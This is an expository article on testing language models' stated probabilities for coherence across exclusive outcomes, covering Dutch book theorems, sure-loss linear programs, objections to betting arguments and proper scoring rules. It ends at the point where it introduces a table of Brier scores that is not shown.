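# Testing language models' probabilities for coherence across exclusive outcomes

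## What probability theory asks of exclusive answers

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Researchers test language models for coherence by asking about events whose logical relations they know in advance, then comparing the probabilities the models give. Suppose a central bank must raise, hold or cut its interest rate at its next meeting, and users ask a model about each outcome in a separate session, so that it can't see its other answers. The model gives a probability of 0.5 for a rise, 0.4 for a hold and 0.3 for a cut.

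These numbers add up to 1.2, so they cannot all be right. If each were correct as a frequency, then over a hundred meetings like this one the bank would raise its rate at about fifty, hold at forty and cut at thirty, which makes a hundred and twenty decisions at a hundred meetings. At least one number is too high, but the numbers alone don't show which. Perhaps the 0.3 should be 0.1, or all three are slightly too high.

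When a model's probabilities for exclusive and exhaustive outcomes don't sum to one, a user's decision can depend on which question they ask. Suppose a firm can pay 70 dollars for a contract that returns 100 dollars if the rate moves in either direction. One analyst asks about a hold, gets 0.4, infers a 0.6 chance of a move, values the contract at 60 dollars and turns it down. A colleague asks about a rise and a cut, adds 0.5 to 0.3, values the same contract at 80 dollars and buys it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes the same problem in automated pipelines, where a program compares a probability with a threshold, then flags a claim or calls in a human. If a model puts 0.7 on "the claim is supported" and 0.6 on "the claim is not supported", the program's action depends on whether its designer phrased the question positively or negatively. Someone who bets at such odds can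 lose money whatever the outcome, a result that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

The questions are asked in separate sessions because a model that answers all three in one reply can adjust its last number to fit the earlier ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use separate sessions to mimic ordinary use, in which questions come from different users with no shared context.

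### The rules on a partition

An event is anything that turns out either true or false, such as "the bank cuts its rate". A partition is a set of mutually exclusive answers, one of which must be true. "The bank raises its rate", "the bank holds its rate" and "the bank cuts its rate" form a partition, but the first two alone do not, because the bank may cut. A stated probability is the number a model gives for an event, or the number a tester computes from the model's outputs. This number need not be a belief, and Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat coherence as a property of responses, regardless of what the model believes, if anything.

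Stated probabilities are coherent if the answers in the partition can be given non-negative weights that add to one, such that the probability of every event equals the total weight of the answers under which that event is true. The probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are not coherent, because the weights would have to be those three numbers, which add to 1.2. The definition yields five rules that a tester can check directly. In these rules, p(E) is the stated probability of an event E, and A₁ to Aₙ are the answers in the partition.

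| Rule | Requirement | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 ≤ p(E) ≤ 1 | No answer gets −0.1 or 1.1 |
| Sum to one | p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ) = 1 | Rise, hold and cut total 1 |
| Complementarity | p(E) + p(not E) = 1 | 0.4 for a hold requires 0.6 for "not a hold" |
| Additivity | p(E or F) = p(E) + p(F), if E and F exclude each other | 0.5 for a rise and 0.1 for a cut require 0.6 for "a rise or a cut" |
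| Monotonicity | p(E) ≤ p(F), if F is true whenever E is | A cut is never more likely than "a rise or a cut" |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms of probability, which are the range, additivity, and a probability of one for whatever must be true. Everything else in the table follows from them. An event and its negation exclude each other and one of them must occur, so by additivity their probabilities sum to one. Repeating this step across all the answers in a partition gives the sum-to-one rule. Monotonicity follows because a wider event consists of the narrower event and a remainder. By additivity, the wider event's probability is the sum of theirs, and the remainder's probability cannot be negative, so the wider event is at least as probable as the narrower one.

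Monotonicity is the easiest rule to check by eye. In a football example from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a model that puts 50% on Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup must put at least 50% on Argentina surviving the group stage. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, also count equal probabilities as a failure. They argue that each of their wider claims covers some real possibility that the narrower claim leaves out. That may well be true of their dataset, but probability theory permits equality.

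Together, the rules leave a forecaster little freedom. Three exclusive answers yield six events worth asking about: each answer alone and each pair joined by "or". Two probabilities determine all six, because the probabilities of the three answers must sum to 1. In general, n answers yield 2ⁿ − 2 such events, but a forecaster can choose only n − 1 probabilities freely. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about the next day's return on a stock, sorted into four bins. They collected 14 probabilities for each case, of which a coherent forecaster can choose only three. A sum-to-one check alone therefore proves little, since asking about more events can reveal an incoherence but cannot remove one. For example, a model may give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to rise, hold and cut, which sum to 1, and then give 0.6 to "a hold or a cut", where additivity requires 0.5.

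The probabilities must sum to one only if the answers form a partition. If the bank might postpone its meeting, then probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 would be coherent, with 0.05 left over for the postponement. A tester who forgot that possibility would wrongly judge the model incoherent. Li and colleagues guarded against this by opening every question with a paragraph that defines three labels and states that there are exactly three and that they exclude one another.

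### Coherent, accurate and calibrated

Coherence concerns how probabilities fit together, so a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model puts 1 on a rise and 0 on both a hold and a cut, and the bank then cuts. The forecast obeyed every rule in the table but gave the actual outcome a probability of 0. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give a milder example of a forecaster who assigns a fair coin 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails.

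An incoherent forecast can also get the answer right. If the bank raises its rate, the model that gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 ranked the true answer highest, and a test that scores only the top choice would mark it correct. But true frequencies obey the rules of probability, so probabilities that matched them exactly would be coherent, as Zhu and Griffiths note. Incoherent probabilities therefore always contain some error, though coherent ones can also be wrong by any amount. The theory of scoring rules makes the link between incoherence and error precise.

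A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, averaged over many cases. For example, about 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 occur. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration can mean little. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated because 0.6 is the base rate of correct answers, but its confidence doesn't distinguish questions it answers reliably from those it guesses at. Its calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If it gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones right, 0.6 is too low by 0.3 on the easy questions and too high by 0.3 on the hard ones.

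A model can be calibrated on every probability it gives and still be incoherent in every case. Consider 200 statements, each with its negation. For 100 of them, the model gives 0.8 to the statement and 0.5 to the negation, and 80 of the statements are true. For the other 100, it gives 0.2 to the statement and 0.5 to the negation, and 20 of the statements are true. The statements' probabilities therefore match how often they are true. So do the negations', since 20 are true in the first group and 80 in the second, which is half of 200. But every pair sums to 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1. Calibration doesn't reveal these errors because they offset each other when the cases are pooled, whereas coherence tests check each case separately.

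A method can also improve a model's measured accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared two ways of sorting requests by the user's intent: choosing a specific label directly, or combining probabilities for broad categories with probabilities for the labels inside each. For a small open model named Laya, the second method raised accuracy on one dataset by 9.2 percentage points, but it also raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.046 to 0.124.

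### A test without an answer key

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires known outcomes, but a coherence test needs only the logical relations between events, which the tester builds into the questions. This is a large advantage when the outcomes are years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, released 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, and a tester can score a model on them immediately. In one of their examples, a forecaster in 2024 gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the presidential election. The two chances add up to 120%, so the error can be seen before the election takes place.

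Testers often ask about past events instead. They then need to know whether the outcomes were in the model's training data, and Paleka and colleagues observe that clear information about this may be missing. Some kinds of question also have no useful past events to draw on; their example is forecasting pandemics before 2020. Leaked outcomes do less harm to a coherence test, but they can make the model look more coherent than it is. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorised every outcome would show no incoherence.

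The more ambitious aim of Fluri and colleagues was to find mistakes in systems that outperform the people testing them. No human can give the correct evaluation of a difficult chess position, but anyone who knows the rules can see that a position and its mirror image, with White's and Black's pieces exchanged, must offer the player to move the same chances. If a program evaluates the two differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if no one can tell which. Other predictions can't be checked because the outcome is never observed. For example, a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that suspect would have committed another crime if released.

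The argument is stronger for probabilities. A single forecast of 0.4 is hard to fault even after the event, because it allows for either outcome, but two forecasts that together break a rule of probability can be faulted before the outcome is known.

Incoherent answers show that some of a model's probabilities are wrong, but Fluri and colleagues note that passing simple checks does not make a model trustworthy. Li and colleagues describe a system that always answers 1/3 when asked about one of three labels and 2/3 when asked about its complement. It would satisfy every rule they test but give no information about any particular case. Some apparent violations are also not the model's fault. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the negations and combinations of their questions, and used another model call to remove those that did not have the intended logical form. When such a filter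 misses a badly written question, the test can mistake the flaw in the question for incoherence in the model.

Psychologists studied people's probability judgments long before anyone tested language models. Their best-known finding is the conjunction error, in which people who read a description of a stereotypical feminist tend to rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" (*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*). Kenneth Hammond distinguished the coherence of judgments from their correspondence with fact, and researchers went on to dispute whether people need coherence to be accurate. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, found that the two rose together among poker players. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian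 learning*, measured coherence in small models trained on an artificial language about orderings. Later that year, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and found both models very inconsistent. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths applied identities from the human research to four language models, and Paleka and colleagues extended the forecasting tests to ten kinds of check. Models have since improved on the easiest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven frontier models almost always pass simple checks, such as whether probabilities sum to one, and that the failures occur on questions where the model must first infer a fact and then reason through it.

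## De Finetti's theorem and the size of a sure loss

De Finetti treated probabilities as prices. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) reconstructs his thought experiment, in which a person posts a price for a bet on each event and must accept bets of any size at those prices, as buyer or seller. For a language model, a probability of 0.4 for a hold becomes a price of 40 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the bank holds its rate. The model that gave 0.5 to a rise, 0.4 to a hold and 0.3 to a cut would pay 1.20 dollars for one ticket of each kind. Exactly one ticket wins, so a bettor who sells it all three keeps 20 cents whatever the bank does. If the probabilities had summed to 0.9, the bettor would have bought the three tickets for 90 cents and collected a dollar.

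A Dutch book is a set of bets that profits the bettor in every outcome. Probabilities that break additivity also allow one. Take the earlier model that gave 0.3 to a hold, 0.2 to a cut and 0.6 to "a hold or a cut". The bettor sells the model the combined ticket for 60 cents and buys the two separate tickets from it for a total of 50 cents. If the bank holds or cuts, the bettor pays out one dollar and receives one dollar. If the bank raises its rate, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 10 cents in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar recipe for each axiom of probability.

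### The theorem and its proof

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) states de Finetti's theorem for a finite list of events. Stated probabilities admit no Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability measure on all the events that can be built from the list with "and", "or" and "not". Extending them means keeping the given numbers and filling in the others without breaking the rules of probability. For a finite list, such an extension exists exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent, since the measure supplies the weights on outcomes that coherence requires.

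The half of the proof showing that coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book is short. If the probabilities are coherent, each ticket's price equals its average payout under the weights, so any combination of purchases and sales has an average profit of zero. A Dutch book would make a profit in every outcome, so its average profit would have to be positive, which is a contradiction. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently published this half in 1955.

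For the other half, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses a geometric method that it credits to de Finetti. The method represents each outcome as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per event. With the events "rise", "hold" and "cut", a rise is the point (1, 0, 0), a hold is (0, 1, 0) and a cut is (0, 0, 1). The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, which fill the triangle between them. An incoherent set p, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), lies outside the triangle.

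Let q be the point of the triangle nearest to p. The bettor stakes the difference q − p on each event, buying where it is positive and selling where it is negative. If outcome c occurs, the profit is (q − p)·(c − p), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This splits into two parts:

(q − p)·(c − p) = (q − p)·(c − q) + (q − p)·(q − p)

The last term is the squared distance from p to q, which is positive because p lies outside the triangle. The term before it can't be negative. If it were, a small step from q towards c would stay inside the triangle and come closer to p, but q is the nearest point. The profit is therefore positive in every outcome, so the bettor has a Dutch book. In the bank example q is about (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), so the bettor sells equal amounts of all three tickets. The same proof works for any finite list of events, with a many-sided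 solid in place of the triangle.

Textbooks usually also require countable additivity, under which the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events must add up too. De Finetti decided in 1929 that a probability need not satisfy this, and defended the view in published exchanges with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. As Regazzini recounts, de Finetti wanted to prove the properties of probability instead of assuming them. From the ban on sure losses he could prove finite additivity, but not countable additivity. Bets on infinitely many events at once would have needed extra assumptions just to define the total gain.

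The dispute over countable additivity makes no difference to tests of language models, because each test uses a finite list of events. Such a list distinguishes only finitely many outcomes. In any infinite sequence of exclusive events built from the list, all but finitely many are impossible and have probability zero, so the sum of the probabilities has only finitely many nonzero terms.

### Measuring the loss with a linear program

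Doubling every stake doubles the bettor's profit, so the size of a Dutch book is meaningful only if the stakes are limited. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to one unit, counting tickets both bought and sold. The sure loss is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee within that limit, which they call arbitrage profit.

To compute it, a tester first lists the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events in the test can distinguish. The tester then builds a matrix M with a row for each event and a column for each atom, entering 1 where the event is true and 0 where it is false. For the model that broke additivity, with 0.5 for a rise as its remaining answer, the matrix looks like this:

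| Event | Stated probability | Rise | Hold | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rise | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hold | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A cut | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hold or a cut | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Write bᵢ for the stake on event i, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and pᵢ for the event's stated probability. The bet costs bᵢpᵢ and returns bᵢMᵢⱼ if atom j occurs. The bettor wants the stakes that make the worst-case profit t as large as possible:

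maximise t, subject to

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every atom j, and

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The tester can turn this into a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves exactly, by writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold, with neither amount negative. For the table's four events, the unknowns are eight amounts and t, with one constraint for each of the three atoms and one for the total stake.

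The solution can differ from the book that a person would try first. Selling the combined ticket and buying the two separate ones, a third of a unit each, guarantees a profit of 0.1/3, or about 0.033. But "a rise" and "a hold or a cut" are negations of each other, and their probabilities sum to 1.1. The best book is to sell half a unit of each, which brings in 0.55 and pays out 0.5, so the model's sure loss is 0.05.

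Andrews notes that the time needed to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of atoms and events. But the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of events. Twenty yes-or-no events with no logical connection have 2²⁰ atoms, about a million. The method therefore suits sets of events that divide up a few outcomes in many ways.

### The loss as a distance from coherence

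The sure loss is also related to how much the stated probabilities must change to become coherent. Suppose we replace them with a coherent set q. Under the weights behind q, the bettor's average profit is b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ). The stakes total at most one unit, so this average can't exceed the largest single correction |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The worst-case profit can't exceed the average, so the largest correction is an upper bound on the sure loss. The tightest such bound comes from the coherent set whose largest correction is smallest.

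Andrews and Sarkar prove that the sure loss reaches this ceiling. A bettor's profit in the worst outcome equals the average profit under the worst set of weights, because an average can never fall below its smallest entry and can put all its weight there. The sure loss is thus the value of a game in which the bettor chooses stakes to maximise the average profit and an opponent chooses weights to minimise it. The profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the weights, so by the minimax theorem it makes no difference who chooses first. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole unit on the event whose price is furthest from its weighted probability, which earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the weights that make the largest gap as small as possible:

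sure loss = the minimum, over coherent q, of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, selling a third of a unit of each ticket brings in 1.2/3 = 0.4 and pays out 1/3 whichever outcome occurs, for a profit of 0.067. Lowering each probability by 0.067 makes the set coherent. Because the profit equals the largest correction, no book with the same total stake can guarantee a larger profit, and no repair can have a smaller largest correction. Given one book and one repair, a tester can check any reported sure loss this way without running the program again.

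The distance also limits the sure loss that rounding alone can cause. Rounding to whole percentages moves each probability by at most 0.005, so if a model's unrounded probabilities were coherent, the sure loss could not exceed 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers the limit to 0.00005.

### A shortcut for one partition, and where it fails

When a test asks only about the k answers in a partition, the program often reduces to a simple formula. Let S be the sum of the stated probabilities. A repair must change that sum by |S − 1|, so the largest correction to any one answer must be at least |S − 1|/k. Equal corrections achieve this minimum. In the bank example, it is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, as before.

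Equal corrections are always possible when S is below one, because every probability rises. When S exceeds one, they are possible only if every probability is at least (S − 1)/k; otherwise at least one would fall below zero. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the shortcut gives 0.8/3, or 0.267, but the third probability cannot go any lower. The other two must fall by a total of 0.8, so the smallest possible correction is 0.4, and the nearest coherent set is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A bettor who sells half a unit of each of the first two tickets collects 0.9 and pays out at most 0.5, so the guaranteed profit is also 0.4.

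The shortcut also understates the sure loss for less extreme probabilities. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.05 sum to 1.35, for which the shortcut gives 0.117, but the true sure loss is 0.15. The exact rule for S above one is to rank the answers from most to least probable, add up the top m probabilities, subtract one and divide by m. The sure loss is the largest result over all m. Here the top two give (1.3 − 1)/2 = 0.15. A test with many labels should use this rule or the full program, since models often give unlikely labels probabilities close to zero.

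### What the number depends on

Adding an event to the test can raise the sure loss but never lower it, because every old Dutch book is still available with a stake of zero on the new event. A model tested on 30 events can therefore have a larger sure loss than one tested on three, even if it is no less coherent on the three they share. A fair comparison between models uses the same events for each. A sure loss of zero shows that a model's probabilities are coherent on the tested events, but not that they are coherent on other events or accurate.

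Because the total stake is limited, an excess of 0.2 spread evenly over three answers gives a sure loss of 0.067, while the same excess spread evenly over ten gives 0.02. The limit also means that losses from separate faults don't add up. A model that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a sure loss of 0.1. If it also gives 0.6 to a rail strike and 0.6 to no strike, the sure loss is still 0.1, because the bettor must divide the same unit between the two sets of bets.

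The measure depends on how the bets are limited, so numbers from papers that use different limits are not comparable. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) limits each bet to one unit instead of limiting the total. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest possible sum of the corrections, a result the paper credits to *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015). On this measure the bank example scores 0.2, and adding the strike forecast to the rain forecast raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) instead divides the loss by the money that one side or the other must put in escrow to cover the bets.

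Whichever limit a tester chooses, the size of the loss may be a poor guide to practical harm. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022), which discusses human beliefs, accepts that anyone open to a Dutch book has probabilities that guide action needlessly badly, but denies that the size of the book measures how badly. It recommends proper scoring rules for that purpose.

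### Objections to betting arguments

Philosophers have used De Finetti's theorem to argue that incoherent people are irrational, but the theorem is purely mathematical, so that conclusion needs further premises. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* lists three: a person's probability for an event is the fair price of a bet on it, the fair price of several bets together is the sum of their separate prices, and accepting avoidable sure losses is irrational. Critics have attacked all three premises.

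A language model asked for a forecast isn't betting and has no money to lose. Malinsky, in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, reports that many scientists dismiss gambling theorems for the same reason, that scientists "don't bet". The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A bookmaker could also take the other side of every bet and give the incoherent person a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book".

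These points count against the claim that incoherence costs people money, but not against the measurement, because the sure loss is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, whether or not anyone bets. The Czech book illustrates this, since prices that guarantee a gain to one side are as incoherent as prices that guarantee it to the other. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat their "profits" as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns.

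Some philosophers regard the bets as a dramatic way of exposing a logical fault. They follow Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were put. This happened to the firm whose two analysts valued the same contract at 60 and 80 dollars. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, develops the comparison with logic by defining people as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that beliefs alone never make a bet fair, since fairness also depends on what a person values. A tester of language models can leave this dispute open, because the test assumes only that the numbers are meant as probabilities of the events.

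The premise about adding prices fails in ordinary situations. The Encyclopedia's example is a man with four dollars who needs two for his bus fare. He might take either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. The betting argument for additivity needs the pair of bets to be acceptable, not just each bet separately. One reply replaces money with utility, a measure of how much the person values each result. Another, from David Christensen, considers only "simple agents" who value nothing but money and value every dollar equally.

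The difficulty doesn't arise for stated probabilities, because nobody asks the model to accept the package. The linear program adds up the payouts, and additivity can be justified without bets, since the number of meetings at which the bank holds or cuts equals the number at which it holds plus the number at which it cuts. The difficulty does arise if a tester asks the model to choose among bets, because a refusal might reflect caution about money.

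Hedden also points out a circularity. The argument calls a bet fair when its expected profit is zero, and calculates that profit by weighting the gain by the probability of winning and the loss by one minus that probability. This assumes that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. The objection is serious for anyone who uses bets to justify the rules of probability, but testers of language models use bets only to measure how far a set of numbers departs from rules the testers already accept.

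Two further objections do restrict how testers should work. Coherence requires a probability of one for every necessary truth, so a person who is unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard of its proof counts as incoherent, though the doubt seems reasonable. Tests meant to detect incoherence rather than ignorance of mathematics should therefore use events whose logical relations are plain from the wording. De Finetti's theorem also concerns the prices of a single bettor. Andrews recommends assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole set of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

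### Goldstein's argument that models must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make a language model's answers coherent when the model answers each question separately. A model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word), then either outputs the most probable one or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Goldstein claims that picking the most likely sentence about a probability is a different task from working out the probability.

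In the example, A and B are exclusive events, and the model's token probabilities are spread over three coherent hypotheses about how likely they are. When asked "how likely is A?", the model gives "30%" a token probability of 0.4, and "10%" and "20%" a token probability of 0.3 each.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
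| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average answer | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always writes its most probable answer, it follows hypothesis 1 on A and on B. On "A or B", it follows hypotheses 2 and 3, which agree and have a combined weight of 0.6, more than hypothesis 1 has. The model therefore answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", although additivity requires 70% for "A or B". Goldstein turns this into a casino game in which the model names prices for bets that pay 100 dollars. The instructions state that money has no diminishing value, which addresses the bus-fare objection. The model has a sure loss of 40 dollars, or 0.133 per unit of total stake.

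The conclusion applies to numbers that a model writes in its reply, not to probabilities that a tester reads from the tokens, for instance by asking "is A true?" and recording the probability of "yes". Goldstein assumes that these token probabilities are coherent. His premise, which he calls semantic coherence, is that the model's probabilities for strings of text derive from the probabilities of what the strings mean, so that "yes" to a question is as probable as "no" to its negation. He defends it as a condition of ideal rationality, but admits that real models violate it. Some that have learned "A is B" fail to recognise "B is A", though this was rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

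Goldstein argues that token probabilities and internal representations are not beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce coherent actions. Even if he is right, a tester can still check whether the probabilities are coherent.

Averaging written answers also avoids the problem. If the model draws its answers at random and a tester asks each question many times, the averages approach the last row of the table (21%, 25% and 46%). These satisfy additivity because a weighted average of coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent. So on Goldstein's premises, random sampling produces noise that averaging removes. Incoherence remains after averaging only if the model always writes its most probable answer.

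The argument also works only if the model is uncertain about which probability to state. Goldstein's general version requires the most likely hypothesis to have a weight below one half. Above one half, its answer is the most probable one on every question, so the written numbers are coherent. The rival hypotheses must also agree with one another on some question, as hypotheses 2 and 3 do on "A or B". Whether the "never" in the title holds therefore depends on how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible answers.

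Goldstein expects the spread to be wide because models learn to predict human text, in which estimates vary, and because training penalises extreme predictions. But developers go on to train chat models to give good answers, and there is no obvious reason why this would preserve the variety of human guesses. Goldstein also concedes that a model which can see its earlier answers, 30% for A and 40% for B, might become certain that the next number is 70%. The same might happen when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the calculation can leave only one sensible final number, though the reasoning may still start from different estimates in different sessions.

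Evidence from one model suggests that the spread can be narrow. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each of their stock-return questions five times, and it gave the same answer all five times on 95% of them. If the most probable answer to a question had a probability below one half, five independent answers would all agree less than 6.25% of the time. On most of these questions, the model's answers were far more concentrated on one number than Goldstein's argument allows. The task may partly explain this, since each question supplied 60 past returns from which the model could count frequencies.

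Its answers were still incoherent, and Goldstein's mechanism can't explain most of that incoherence. Suppose a model is almost certain to write 0.40 for one event, 0.38 for another that excludes it, and 0.82 for "one or the other". No coherent hypothesis contains those three numbers, so the model can't be choosing among coherent hypotheses. In such a case the assumption of semantic coherence has failed, and failures of that kind are not inherent in next-word prediction, unlike the ones Goldstein describes.

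## Scoring rules and forecasts that could be better whatever happens

De Finetti also defined coherence using penalties instead of bets. Each probability receives a penalty that depends on how far it is from the truth. A set of probabilities is incoherent if some other set would receive a smaller total penalty in every outcome. This definition is equivalent to the one based on sure betting losses, as *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) recounts. The penalty definition suits language models better, since they give forecasts but don't bet.

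### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule is a formula for the penalty a forecast receives. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from adjusting their forecasts to improve their ratings. The philosopher John Norton explains in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* how other ratings encouraged this. If an employer counted exact hits, a forecaster did best to name the most probable temperature, but if the employer averaged the absolute errors, it was better to name the median.

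The Brier score gives a probability x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event occurs and x² if it doesn't, then adds the penalties for all the events. A forecast of 0.5 for a rise, 0.4 for a hold and 0.3 for a cut has a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50 if the bank raises its rate, 0.70 if it holds and 0.90 if it cuts. The logarithmic score instead uses a penalty of −ln x for an event that occurs and −ln(1 − x) for one that doesn't. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes, such as a probability of 0 for an event that occurs, where the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

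Both scores are strictly proper. This means that a forecaster who believes an event has probability b expects the lowest penalty from announcing b, and a higher one from announcing any other number. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for announcing x is

b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x² = b(1 − b) + (x − b)²,

and the last term is zero only when x equals b. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes 0.6. Announcing 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, and announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute error, the same exaggeration would lower it from 0.48 to 0.47, and the forecaster would do best to announce 1. (Whether a language model has any reason to report honestly is a separate question.)

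Absolute error has a worse fault, which the philosopher James Joyce shows with a fair die in *Accuracy and Coherence*. If a forecaster gives each face a probability of 1/6, the absolute errors add up to 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, whichever face comes up. If the forecaster instead gives every face a probability of 0, the total error is 1. The second forecast scores better on every roll, even though it treats every possible result as impossible.

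A common short form of the logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln x, where x is the probability assigned to the true answer, and ignores the false answers. This works when the probabilities sum to one by construction, as a model's next-token probabilities do. It fails when a model states each probability separately, because a model that gives 1 to a rise, 1 to a hold and 1 to a cut receives no penalty whatever happens. A tester can fix this by adding the sum of the stated probabilities to the penalty. An answer given probability x then adds x to the penalty if it is false and x − ln x if it is true. If the answer is true with probability b, its expected penalty is x − b ln x, which is lowest at x = b, so the corrected score is strictly proper.

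### The dominance theorem

One forecast dominates another if it scores better in every possible outcome. The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers any finite list of events and any penalty that adds up continuous, strictly proper scores for the separate events. It has two halves:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast dominates it.
- If a forecast is coherent, every other forecast scores worse than it in at least one outcome.

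De Finetti had proved this for the quadratic score, or Brier score. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley extended the result to many other scores, but only after a transformation of the probabilities. Predd and colleagues removed the need for the transformation and allowed a different score for each event.

The paper's example uses two overlapping events, E and F, where F occurs whenever E does. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F breaks monotonicity. A coherent forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has a lower Brier score in all three possible outcomes: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events occur, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

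Later work relaxed the conditions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, recounts that the theorem also holds for continuous scores computed from the forecast as a whole instead of by adding up a score for each event. Pruss found the weakest condition that can replace continuity. He also constructed a strictly proper score that is discontinuous at one point and fails that condition, so continuity can't simply be dropped. The Brier and logarithmic scores are continuous, so this problem doesn't affect testers who use them.

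### Proof for the Brier score

The proof uses the same geometry as the Dutch book, where p is the point for the stated probabilities, c the point for the outcome and q the coherent point nearest to p. The Brier score of p is the squared distance from p to c. Going from p to c by way of q gives

|c − p|² = |c − q|² + |q − p|² + 2(q − p)·(c − q).

By the proof of de Finetti's theorem, the product at the end can't be negative. So q's score is lower than p's in every outcome, by at least the squared distance between p and q.

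For the other half, suppose p is coherent and r is any other forecast. We average each forecast's penalty over the outcomes, using the weights that make p coherent. By the formula for the expected penalty, r's average exceeds p's by the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts. Since r's average penalty is higher, r must score worse than p in at least one outcome. This half of the proof works for every strictly proper score.

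In the bank example, subtracting 0.067 from each probability gives the nearest coherent forecast. The more familiar correction is to divide each probability by their sum, 1.2. The table gives the Brier scores of the original forecast and the two corrected ones.

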